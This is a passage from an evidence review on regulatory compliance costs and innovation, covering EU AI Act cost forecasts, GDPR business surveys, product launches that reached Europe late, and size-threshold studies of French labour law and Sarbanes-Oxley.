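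Asking workers directly gives a much larger estimate. Morikawa (2025), in *Compliance Costs of Government Rules and Regulations*, surveyed workers in Japan and estimated that compliance takes about 20% of all labour. Nearly half of the workers did some compliance work. Japan is unlikely to be five times as heavily regulated as the United States, so the difference in method probably explains part of the gap. A survey can pick up scattered hours that job descriptions miss, but workers may also count tasks that their firm would do without any rule, such as keeping accounts.

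There is less evidence on technology firms. Trebbi and colleagues list the 25 industries with the highest shares on their cautious measure. Makers of computers and electronics rank eleventh, at 2.6%, about twice the share at the average firm. Software publishing, data processing and internet services are not on the list, so each must have been below 2.1%, the lowest share listed. But the data end in 2014, before the GDPR applied and before any of the AI laws, so they are a poor guide to what these firms spend now.

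### Compliance costs and productivity in American states

Andrews and colleagues also compared the change in each state's compliance costs between 2012–2017 and 2018–2023 with the change in its output per worker. The OECD (2025) reports that the average increase in compliance costs, about 3%, was associated with 0.5% lower labour productivity and a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of workers employed by firms less than five years old. The second effect is fairly large, since that share was only 9.8% in the median state.

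The productivity estimate is surprisingly large. If compliance takes 4% of wages, a 3% increase brings it to 4.12%. Even if the extra hours produced nothing, output would fall by only about 0.12%, a quarter of the estimated loss. The rest would have to come from other effects of regulation, such as fewer new firms or projects that companies dropped, or from a flaw in the comparison.

The OECD's comparison adjusts for each state's starting level of productivity but not for changes in its mix of industries, which may be a flaw. If a state loses a large software company, chemical plants and utilities make up more of its remaining payroll, so its compliance share rises and its productivity may fall, although no rule has changed. The mix of industries does affect the measure. In a ProMarket research note based on the Trebbi measure, Texas ranks 21st for compliance costs but 37th after an adjustment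 for its industries.

The year-by-year results are weaker. In the first few years after an increase in compliance costs, the effect on productivity is not statistically significant. After four years it becomes significant, but only at the 68% level. If compliance costs had no effect, about one estimate in three would reach that level by chance. The OECD defends this level as standard for estimates of this kind, though economists more often require 90% or 95%. A delayed effect would make sense if compliance costs mainly deter new firms, but slow industrial change could produce the same pattern.

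### The 17 percent figure and other EU forecasts

Payroll data cannot yet show what AI laws cost because many of the duties are new or have not begun, so the debate relies on forecasts. The most quoted forecast is that the AI Act could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. Marino and Lane (2026), for example, write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that compliance could account for up to 17% of a system's total expense, citing a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues.

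Before the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, a team led by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, studied compliance costs for the Commission. For a hypothetical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, the team estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. The estimate assumed that the firm was not already doing any of the required work, such as testing the system's accuracy or keeping records, so it was an upper limit for high-risk systems. Most AI systems are not high-risk.

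The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, applied the 17% to AI spending in general and concluded that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Laurer and colleagues, who had worked on the CEPS study, wrote their paper to correct this reading. Marino and Lane cite that paper for the 17% but omit its main qualification, that the figure applies only to high-risk systems.

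The Commission's 2021 forecast was much lower. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking the system. The gap between 4% and 17% depends largely on how much of the work a careful firm would do anyway. A developer of medical software that already tests its products for accuracy would be near the lower figure.

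A more recent range, which Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, is €23,850 to €40,400 per system for products that already fall under safety rules. Mills adds that other high-risk systems would cost more. This is hard to reconcile with the CEPS figure of €29,000 for a firm that starts from nothing, so the two estimates must count different things. The range equals 14% to 24% of the cost of a €170,000 system but less than 0.5% of the cost of a €10 million one, so a percentage based on one hypothetical product is of little use to other developers.

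Marino and Lane also cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems. That probably includes the cost of setting up a quality-management system, a set of company-wide procedures for designing and checking products. A firm pays most of that cost once and can spread it over everything it sells, so counting the full €400,000 for each product would overstate the total. For a start-up with a single product, though, the whole cost falls on that product.

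In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and forecast that its simplification plans would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This total covers data and privacy rules as well as AI, so it cannot be compared directly with the forecasts for the AI Act. The package also moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Mills points out that this gives firms more time but does not change the cost of the work.

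### California's forecast and three language models

California's forecast is easier to follow because each step is a simple multiplication. Rinehart (2025) explains it in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The state had drafted rules under its consumer privacy law that would make businesses assess the privacy risks of how they use personal data. The rules would also let consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

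The state's economists expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768 per business. They expected complying with the rules on automated decisions to take 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. They expected costs after the first year to fall to between 15% and 30% of those amounts.

The economists did not know how many businesses the rules would cover. The privacy law applied to 52,326 businesses, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of those businesses had to comply. For risk assessments, this gave first-year costs of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, which they averaged to get $207 million. The same method gave $835 million for automated decisions.

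Rinehart rightly objects to the averaging, since the average does not match any stated view of how many firms the rules would cover. California later narrowed the rules before adopting them, so the totals do not apply to the final version. Rinehart also notes that small firms may have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

Rinehart's ten-year totals are far too high. Working from the state's numbers, Rinehart estimates that the automated-decision rules will cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine adds up to between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion, even before discounting later years. Rinehart's total for risk assessments is also about nine times too high.

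Rinehart then asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed. The exercise also covered a proposed US Commerce Department rule that would have required developers of advanced AI to report to the government every quarter.

| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
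| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, which suggests that officials underestimate the costs. The first-year estimates from Claude and Grok fit this pattern, though Grok's was only slightly higher than the official one for the federal rule. ChatGPT's were often lower than the official ones. For later years, all three models estimated more work than California did.

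These answers are weak evidence about real costs because none is based on hours a company recorded. The models learned from text that probably includes consultants' advertising and industry complaints, so even where they agree, they may be repeating the same sources. On the federal rule, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's. An agency could still use such answers to look for tasks it had forgotten, such as staff training. To find out whether the models estimate well, researchers would need to ask them about existing rules and compare the answers with firms' time records.

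Official forecasts can be unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their staff's personal judgment and had few ways to check the results.

For the companies that train the most advanced models, even the highest number in the table is small. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so Claude's 1,140 hours is just over half of one person's time. Such reporting could matter to a large AI developer if it delayed a release or required the attention of a few key researchers, but the hours themselves would not noticeably reduce its research.

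### Whether AI tools are lowering the cost

Much compliance work is reading rules and writing documents, which language models can do quickly. Marino and Lane propose automating far more of it, with software that would monitor an AI system throughout its life. An "Inspector" would check the system against the law, and a "Mechanic" would fix whatever failed, for example by correcting errors in the training data. Marino and Lane argue that human reviewers cannot keep up with systems that change constantly, and that automation will make compliance cheaper.

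Marino and Lane propose a design and a way to test it, but they do not measure any savings. Some costs would also remain under their design. If the Inspector wrongly passes a system, the firm may face a fine, so someone has to make sure that the Inspector works. Developers often use data from outside suppliers, and Marino and Lane describe checking such data without direct access to it as an unsolved problem.

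Good measurements of what AI tools save are hard to find. The American payroll data are a poor test because they end before AI agents became widely used and rely on general job descriptions. They show no saving, since the share of wages spent on compliance was higher in 2024 than in 2012. But the measured cost would fall only if firms employed fewer compliance officers or paid them less. It stays the same if an officer finishes a report in half the time and starts on another.

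A better study would time the same task at similar firms with and without AI tools, and count the hours lawyers spend checking the result. If the savings are real, small firms have the most to gain relative to their revenue. If the dental-software firm could get its data contracts for €500 instead of €8,000, the cost would fall from 0.8% of its revenue to 0.05%. For a competitor with a hundred times the revenue, the same saving would be less than 0.01% of revenue.

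### Why a cost is not a measure of lost research

Even an accurate estimate of compliance costs would not show whether research fell. Two software firms may each spend 2% of their wage bill on compliance, but one hires a specialist out of its profits while the other, short of cash, takes an engineer off a new product.

A rule can also stop a project without adding to measured costs. Simkovic and Zhang point out that when a law prohibits a line of business, firms may close it and spend nothing on compliance. The measured cost is also zero when a firm drops a project because a law is unclear, as the dental-software firm might with its model for predicting missed appointments.

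## What firms report: surveys and delayed products

Payroll data don't show the projects that firms give up, so researchers have to ask firms about them. In surveys of German companies, the share that blamed the GDPR for the loss of an innovative project ranged from 14% to 100%, depending on the year.

### How a German survey went from 14% to 100%

These figures come from Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, which has surveyed companies about the GDPR since 2016. According to Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026), interviewers telephone managers, heads of IT, lawyers or data-protection officers at 500 to 600 companies with at least 20 employees, across all industries. Bitkom weights the answers to represent the German economy. Its sample is better than those of most trade associations.

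In 2019 Bitkom asked companies whether new, innovative projects had failed because of the GDPR, and 14% said yes (Dehmel and Kelber, 2019, *DS-GVO, ePrivacy, Brexit*). A year later the figure was 56% (Dehmel and Kelber, 2020, *DS-GVO und Corona*).

| Year | Companies reporting a lost project | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | Projects that failed |
| 2020 | 56% | Projects that failed, with separate answers for four types |
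| 2021 | 86% because of unclear rules, 76% because of specific ones | Projects that failed or that the company stopped |
| 2022 and 2023 | 100% | Projects that failed or never started in the past 12 months |
| 2024 | 63% | Projects that failed or never started in the past 12 months |
| 2025 | 70% | Plans that the company has ever stopped |

The 2021 figures are from Bitkom's *Datenschutz setzt Unternehmen unter Dauerdruck* (2021). E3 Magazine reported the 2022 figure of 100%, and Bitkom (2023) repeated it under the heading "GDPR stops innovation everywhere". The 63% figure is from Bitkom's 2024 survey, and the 70% figure is from its *Datenschutz wird immer öfter zur Innovations-Bremse* (2025).

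*Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 evidence review by Martin and von Grafenstein, suggests that the law's effects may have taken time to appear after 2019. That is possible, but the questionnaire also changed. From 2020, Bitkom asked about particular types of project, such as shared databases or the use of AI. A list reminds people of projects they had forgotten, and a company probably counts towards the total if it says yes to any item.

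Listing more types of project can raise a survey's headline figure, because a company counts if it says yes to any of them. In 2023 Bitkom published results for eight types, with between 26% and 59% of companies saying yes to each. If the answers were unrelated, only about 2% of companies would say no to all eight, and the headline would be 98%. The same calculation for the four types in 2020 gives 75%. Real totals should usually be lower, because a company with one blocked project is more likely to have another. The 56% reported in 2020 fits that, but the 100% reported in 2023 does not. It would mean that practically every German company with 20 employees, including bakeries and building firms, lost an innovative project to a single law within a year.

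The headline figure then fell by 37 percentage points in a year when the GDPR did not change, so it is safer to follow one type of project. The share of companies that blamed data protection for the loss of a data pool, a database they planned to share with partners, was 41% in 2020, 54% in 2021, 52% in 2022 and 59% in 2023. For AI projects, the share stayed between 31% and 36%. Frustration with the GDPR probably grew, but far less than the headline figures suggest. *Ten Years of GDPR* also gives the 59% for data pools as a 2025 result, although its chart ends in 2023.

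Despite the changes to the questionnaire, more companies blamed unclear rules than specific requirements every time Bitkom published both figures from 2019 to 2023. The shares were 11% and 5% in 2019, and 92% and 86% in 2023. This supports the argument that uncertainty deters projects, though a cautious data-protection officer may also call a rule unclear when they understand it but dislike what it requires.

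### Wording, sponsors and the missing comparison

Much of Bitkom's *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026), a survey of 603 companies, consists of statements that respondents can agree or disagree with. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, so the choice of statements affects the results. In the survey, 81% agreed that the GDPR complicates their business processes, but 67% agreed that it had improved their data security. Uncertainty about the GDPR's exact requirements was a challenge for 82%, while 58% agreed that data protection creates legal certainty for developing AI. At least 40% of the companies must have given both of these last two answers. Some may have had good reasons for doing so, but a lobbyist could quote either figure without the other.

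Survey respondents also see more harm from regulation in the wider economy than in their own firm. In 2019, 29% of companies told Bitkom that the GDPR prevents innovation in the EU, twice the share that reported a failed project of their own.

ZEW, a German economic research institute, asked companies a more neutral question. Martin and von Grafenstein report that in 2019, 35% of the companies it surveyed said the GDPR had complicated innovation, less than 5% said it had helped and 40% saw no effect. The share reporting a negative effect ranged from about 40% to 59% across finance, media and professional services. Information and communications companies gave the most positive answers, but about 35% of them reported harm and only 15% a benefit.

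In 2019 Bitkom reported a lower figure than ZEW, 14% against 35%, even though the trade association has an interest in weaker privacy rules. The gap came from a difference in the questions, because a law can complicate many projects without stopping them. By 2024 Bitkom had the higher figure, with 52% of companies saying the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, compared with 24% of the information-economy firms in ZEW's survey who said it hindered or prevented it.

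Neither survey has a comparison group. Companies often abandon projects because the budget runs out or the software doesn't work, and a manager who remembers a legal objection may forget that the project was already in trouble. Martin and von Grafenstein accept that the surveys don't prove causation or show how large the loss is. They still conclude from the wider evidence that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation, and call Bitkom's "high and rising" numbers concerning. The numbers are high, but the rise is the least reliable part of the series. A separate econometric study based on ZEW's data found no fall in total innovation up to 2020.

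### Seven percent of turnover and four percent of wages

In July 2026 Technology Ireland, which represents technology companies in Ireland, published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Ibec's *Coherent legislation critical for tech scaling, finds new Technology Ireland report* (2026), the press release from its parent association, states that companies spend an average of 7% of their EU turnover on "resolvable frictions", meaning costs that better rules could avoid. But in the passage of the study quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Calls for Government to focus on simplifying digital regulations*, the 7% is the total cost of complying with EU digital rules. The press release therefore counts all compliance costs as avoidable, including the cost of properly protecting customers' data.

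This 7% is not directly comparable with the OECD's estimate that compliance takes about 4% of American wages, because the two percentages have different bases. The dental-software firm's turnover of €1 million is twice its wage bill of €500,000.

| | Amount | Share of turnover | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of turnover | €70,000 | 7% | 14% |
| 4% of wages | €20,000 | 2% | 4% |

For this firm, the Irish figure is three and a half times the OECD's, not twice. For a firm whose wages are a tenth of its turnover, it would be 17.5 times as large. The two figures also cover different costs. The OECD's covers staff pay for complying with all kinds of regulation across the whole economy. The Irish study covers only digital rules and only technology companies, and a company asked for its total costs would normally include lawyers and software as well as pay. Converting one figure into the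 other requires knowing each company's wages and outside fees.

The Irish companies also reported that compliance takes up 12% of their EU workforce. At the dental-software firm, 12% of wages would be €60,000, so the figures of 12% of staff and 7% of turnover are consistent. But 12% is about three times the share of European employment that the OECD attributes to all regulation. Companies may be counting everyone who does some compliance work as full-time compliance staff. Companies with the highest costs also have the most reason to answer such a survey, and neither the press release nor the newspaper gives the number that responded.

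In the same survey, 73% of companies said compliance had delayed product launches, and the same share said it had led them to offer fewer features. These answers are more relevant to research than the spending figures, but a week's delay to one minor feature would count the same as a year's delay to a major product. Technology Ireland's director claimed that every euro spent on these frictions comes directly out of research, development and growth, but this need not be true of a profitable company.

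### What founders and investors expect

A 2026 survey of founders by DutchBasecamp, a start-up support organisation, produced similar results. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, backed the survey. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 45% of founders had paused or cancelled features, 58% had delayed entering another EU country and 44% had lost or delayed deals. Nearly a quarter said they spent more than 30% of their budget on compliance, which is believable for a three-person company with a medical product but not for a typical software start-up.

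In the survey, 24% of founders said they had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. ITPro compares this with an estimate from the European Commission's research centre that between 3.3% and 4.3% of start-ups with venture funding move their headquarters for any reason. Most founders who consider leaving evidently stay, though those surveyed may be an unusual group, or some may move later.

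*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. The AI Act was still a draft, so the survey could only measure expectations. Liebl and Klein work for appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, and ran the survey with national AI associations. About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, while 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the report's summary but about 12% in its body.

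The most influential finding was that at least a third of the start-ups thought their main product would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of all AI systems would be. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because AI start-ups are not a random sample of AI systems. The founders also had to classify their own products from a draft law, and 35% had not looked at the Act before the survey. Liebl and Klein gave them guidance but acknowledge that they could not tell how well the founders understood it.

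The questionnaire may have encouraged gloomy answers. Founders read that providers of high-risk systems face "comprehensive obligations", rated how difficult each requirement would be, and said how they would respond. The investor sample was very small. The 73% who expected European start-ups to become less competitive correspond to about 11 firms, and 40% of the investors had not studied the Act beforehand. Their answers still matter because a start-up can lose funding over an investor's mistaken belief about a law, but investment records are needed to show whether this happened.

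The survey also includes an interview with the founder of a health-care start-up that had trained a model to predict how much donated blood a hospital would need each day. Early results were promising, and the model might have reduced how much blood hospitals throw away. The project ended because the hospitals' data-protection officers had no way to give the company the training data it needed. The founder was also developing a model to warn doctors of rising pressure in a patient's brain. Certifying it as a medical device would have cost €300,000 to €400,000, and the company expected to wait about a year before anyone could assess it. Because the AI Act would add to these rules, the founder was considering a move from medicine to AI for music and other creative work.

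Unlike a percentage, this story identifies the product, the point at which work stopped and the people who stopped it. It can't show how common such cases are, or whether the model would have worked in practice.

### Products that reached Europe late

Large companies' delays are easier to check because their launches are public.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | What the company blamed |
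|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter | July 2023 | December 2023 | Laws due to apply in 2024 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | Privacy regulators' objections to its training data |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies | Unpredictable EU regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA |
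| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | DMA |
| Apple's new Siri on iPhones | 2026 | Not with the 2026 software release | DMA |

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for writing, summarising and editing pictures. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold the features back in the EU because the DMA might force it to open its products in ways that endangered privacy and security. The Commission had designated the iPhone's operating system under the DMA but not the Mac's. Apple released the features on Macs in the EU in October 2024, at the same time as in the United States, but released them on iPhones in the EU five months later. That difference is hard to explain without the DMA.

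But the DMA did not prohibit the features. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's announcement an open admission that the company was withholding AI where it would have to allow competition. For many Europeans, the effective delay was also shorter than five months, because Apple Intelligence initially worked only in English. The update that brought it to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so a German speaker who wanted to use it in German would have had to wait until March 2025 anyway.

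Meta's Threads app shows how a law can delay a product even before the company has to comply with it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a gatekeeper combines personal data from different services, and Threads was closely tied to Instagram accounts. When Meta launched Threads in July 2023, it held the app back from the EU, then released it there that December with an option to browse without a profile. The DMA's duties did not apply to Meta until March 2024. Meta needed about five months either to adapt the product or to become comfortable with the legal risk, and outsiders can't tell which.

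In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under the GDPR, asked the company to delay training its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. Meta complied, but called the request a step backwards for European innovation and said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant. In March 2025 it launched the assistant, Meta AI, in the EU without having trained it on Europeans' posts, and it began that training in May. The pause in training lasted about 11 months, but the launch shows that Meta could offer a version without the disputed data.

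The restriction on Llama matters more for research than a late phone feature does, because other developers build products on Llama models. Under the licence, companies based in the EU had no right to use the versions that process images. A start-up in Paris could choose another model, but it had one fewer to experiment with than a competitor in London.

These six cases are not a random sample, since people notice the products that arrive late. Apple's published list of features delayed by the DMA has the same limitation. A proper count would cover everything a company launched in a given period and record how many products reached the EU on time. It would also include delays in countries without such laws, because companies often launch first in the United States for reasons of language or cost.

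Apple and Meta also had an interest in the explanation they gave. Apple was in dispute with the Commission over how far it must open the iPhone, and in September 2025 it called for the repeal of the DMA, so it stood to gain if customers blamed the law. A long delay is still stronger evidence than a complaint, because a company can lose sales and users by holding back a product. The evidence is weaker when the product is a free feature on a phone that people will buy anyway. Comparing iPhones with Macs can link a delay to a law, but it doesn't show whether the company could have complied sooner if it had wanted to.

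### Inside Meta's privacy review

Meta's privacy programme gives a rare view of compliance inside a large technology company. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, announced that Facebook, as Meta was then called, would pay a $5 billion penalty and accept new privacy restrictions (FTC, 2019). The settlement required the company to change how it develops products and added an independent assessor to look for weaknesses. Facebook's chief financial officer warned investors that the work would make some product development "more difficult, time-consuming, and costly" (Fortune, 2019).

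Six years later, the company described the result very differently. In *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*, Protti (2025), Meta's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the privacy programme helped the company "build, innovate and ship products faster". Meta had spent more than $8 billion on the programme since 2019. More than 3,000 employees supported it, and it reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month.

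This works out to about $1.3 billion a year, or a little over 1% of Meta's revenue in that period. If the 3,000 employees did nothing but reviews, each review would take about two months of one person's time, but many of them build privacy tools or do other work, so the true figure must be lower. Even a few weeks of staff time per review would be a burden mainly for small experiments.

Meta's reported research and development spending rose from about $14 billion in 2019 to about $44 billion in 2024. It might have risen further without the settlement, and some of the increase may be compliance work, but a very large compliance bill did not stop Meta, a rich company, from expanding its research.

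Both of Meta's statements about speed suited their audience. A company that warns investors of a risk protects itself against lawsuits if the risk comes true, so it has reason to be pessimistic. In 2025 Meta was writing for the public and for regulators, who had doubted the programme. Fortune (2023) reported the FTC's claim that the assessor had found gaps posing "substantial risks to the public". High compliance costs were evidence of good behaviour in that dispute, and Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it would have invested more than $5 billion by the end of that year and that the assessment then under way had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours.

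If reviews did become faster, automation may explain why. Protti describes software that writes privacy rules directly into the code, so that a product follows them without a separate check each time. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex issues. The claim that Meta ships faster remains untested because the company gave no figures for how long features took to go from proposal to release before and after 2019.

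## Rules that begin at a size threshold

A rule that applies only above a certain size provides a comparison group, which the surveys of German and Irish companies lacked. If a law covers firms with at least 50 employees, a firm with 48 and a firm with 52 have much the same costs, customers and access to credit, but only the second has to comply. If the second does less research, the law is probably the reason. A recession would affect both firms, so it would not explain the difference.

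Comparing firms just above and just below a size threshold isolates the rule's effect only if firms fall on either side roughly by chance. Firms that dislike the rule may stay below the threshold on purpose, and then the two groups differ in ambition as well as in their legal duties. Some economists address this problem by studying thresholds that firms could not have known about in advance. Others use the avoidance as evidence of the rule's cost, because a firm that gives up growth to escape a rule reveals how much complying would cost it.

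### Fifty employees in France

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. It also had to share profits with its workers, according to *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021), which describes the rules before 2018. Many firms stopped growing just below 50 employees. In 2000, France had about three times as many firms with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55.

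Aghion and colleagues matched tax records for 1994–2007 with patents for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they first appeared in the data. Only 4,084 of these firms filed a patent in that period. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, then drops just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rises again, but less steeply. They did not find this flattening in Britain or the United States, where labour rules do not increase so sharply at 50 employees.

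The dip in innovation just below the threshold could appear even if no firm cut its research. If unambitious firms stay at 49 employees while inventive ones quickly grow past that size, few of the firms just below the threshold will be inventive.

A second test deals with much of this problem by looking at how firms respond to changes in foreign demand, which are largely outside their control. The economists calculated how fast foreign demand was growing for the products of each of 20,640 exporting manufacturers. They used each country's imports from everywhere except France, weighted by the products and destinations the firm started with. For example, a firm that already sold machine parts to China would gain from a Chinese boom it did nothing to cause.

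On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded far less, and their estimated response was negative, which suggests that some shelved research to avoid growing past 50. The result held when the economists allowed each firm its own trend in patenting, so permanent differences in ambition between firms are unlikely to explain it.

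### From a profit tax to a national loss

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as an extra tax on the profits of every firm with 50 or more employees. In their model, a firm consists of product lines that all earn the same profit, and it adds a line when its research succeeds and it takes a market from a rival. With their numbers, a firm reaches 50 employees at about 14 lines, and the tax is 2.6%. The table applies these numbers to an example firm, using an invented profit of €100,000 per line.

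| Position of the firm | Gain from one more line | Innovation compared with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 50 employees | €100,000 | 100% |
| One line short of the threshold | €100,000 − 2.6% of €1.4 million = €63,600 | about 40% |
| Above the threshold | €100,000 − 2.6% of €100,000 = €97,400 | about 95% |

The firm one line short of the threshold stands to lose the most, because adding a fourteenth line would also subject its other thirteen to the tax. The last column is the square of the remaining gain (0.636² is about 0.40). Squaring reflects an assumption about how quickly returns to research diminish, which the economists took from earlier work on firms of similar size.

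The 2.6% figure is inferred from patents, not from company accounts. Above 50 employees, patenting rises with firm size only 94.9% as steeply as it does below 45. If innovation is proportional to the square of the after-tax gain, then (1 − τ)² = 0.949, which gives a tax rate τ of about 0.026.

With this tax, France has 5.7% less innovation than it would without the rules, enough to lower annual growth from 1.72% to 1.62%. The 5.7% is from the published version; the 2021 working paper by Aghion and colleagues estimated 5.4%. About 80% of the loss comes from less innovation at firms of a given size, and about 10% from fewer new firms. The welfare loss is equivalent to permanently cutting everyone's consumption by at least 2.2%. This figure accounts for the money saved on research but excludes the separate harm from keeping productive firms small, which an earlier study estimated at 1.3% to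 3.4%.

These national figures are much less certain than the result of the export demand test. The two slopes in the patent data differ by less than the standard error of the difference, so the data are also consistent with a tax of zero. The economists drew 100,000 new pairs of slopes to reflect this uncertainty, and the middle half of the resulting losses ranged from 1.0% to 10.5%. Varying the assumption about diminishing returns within the range found in earlier research gives losses of 2.9% to 9.2%. Two different methods give larger estimates for exporting manufacturers, at 14% to 15%, but these firms patent far more than most.

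The estimated national loss also depends on treating the rules as a tax that grows with profits. A works-council budget set as a share of payroll grows with the firm, but a health and safety committee costs much less per employee at a firm of 500 than at a firm of 50. If most of the costs were like the committee's, large firms would have little reason to cut research, and the national loss would probably be smaller.

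The model does not include any benefits to workers. Aghion and colleagues note that the rules may give employees better insurance and more say in how the firm is run, which can build trust. France could reasonably decide that these benefits are worth the 2.2% loss.

### Small inventions and large ones

In the French data, the rules appear to deter only incremental innovation. A firm with 49 employees gains little from an improvement that would take it to 51, but a breakthrough that would take it to 80 is still worth the cost. The weak response to export demand showed up clearly only among the 90% of patents that later patents cited least. A second measure, based on how far a patent's wording departs from earlier patents in its field, gave a similar result. Allowing for both kinds of invention lowers the estimated national loss only slightly, to 5.3%.

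The estimate for major inventions is close to zero but imprecise, because few firms of this size file highly cited patents. Its margin of error includes a complete loss of the normal response to demand. Other research on labour law has produced mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinationals by Griffith and Macartney, who found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation. They also cite work by Acharya and others, who found that protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees with secure jobs are more willing to put effort into new ideas.

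French firms near the threshold also changed the kind of research they did. When demand grew, they became more likely to patent labour-saving technology, which would let them produce more without hiring a fiftieth employee.

Patents are a weak guide to how a software firm would respond to a size threshold. Two-thirds of the patenting firms in the French sample were manufacturers, and the effect near the threshold was about 40% smaller when the economists added other industries. They attribute this to patents being a noisier measure of innovation outside manufacturing. If a software company dropped a project to stay at 49 employees, patent records might not show it. Labour rules also make it more expensive to employ people, so a firm can partly avoid them by automating, but it cannot avoid a privacy law that way.

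### The $75 million line in American audit law

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. From 2004, Section 404 applied to companies whose shares held by outside investors were worth at least $75 million, a measure called public float. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them from it permanently.

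The check is expensive for a small company. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. One biotechnology company expected its fees to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000. Several such companies told regulators that they would spend the savings from an exemption on research, though they were asking for the exemption at the time.

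Studies reach opposite conclusions about the effect on research. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2018) compared firms that had to comply with firms under $75 million that could delay. Patents and citations fell significantly at the firms that had to comply, and fell most at those short of money or at high risk of lawsuits.

In *The Innovation and Reporting Consequences of Financial Regulation for Young Life-Cycle Firms*, Allen, Lewis-Western and Valentine (2022) studied companies that were not yet profitable and relied on outside capital. They used a form of difference-in-differences to compare these companies with mature ones that also had to comply and young ones that were exempt. In testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) reported that the young companies spent less on research and filed fewer patents after the auditor's check began. Their inventions also became safer and narrower,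 and led to fewer later inventions. Mature companies were affected less and produced more reliable accounts, but the researchers did not find that benefit among the young ones.

Allen found that exploratory research suffered most, which is almost the reverse of the French finding. The two rules probably work in different ways. French labour law made it costly to grow, which matters most for an invention that brings only a little growth. Section 404 moved decisions up the management hierarchy and added formal procedures. Allen argues that these changes are a poor fit for research that depends on quick, independent decisions and frequent failure. The testimony gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

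Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, found no evidence that it had. They re-examined an influential study by Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, who had found that American firms invested less and took fewer risks after the act than British and Canadian firms did. Albuquerque and Zhu found that the decline began in 1999, three years before Congress passed the act.

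They then compared companies with a float just above and just below $75 million, using a sample of 455 small companies from 2002 to 2005. They sorted the companies by their float in 2002, before anyone knew what the threshold would be, so companies could not have adjusted their float to avoid the rule. Combined investment in equipment and research rose more at the companies that had to comply than at the others. The companies that complied did not hoard cash or see their share prices become less volatile, either of which would have suggested that they were taking fewer risks. They also obtained larger bank loans with less collateral, probably because lenders trusted their accounts more.

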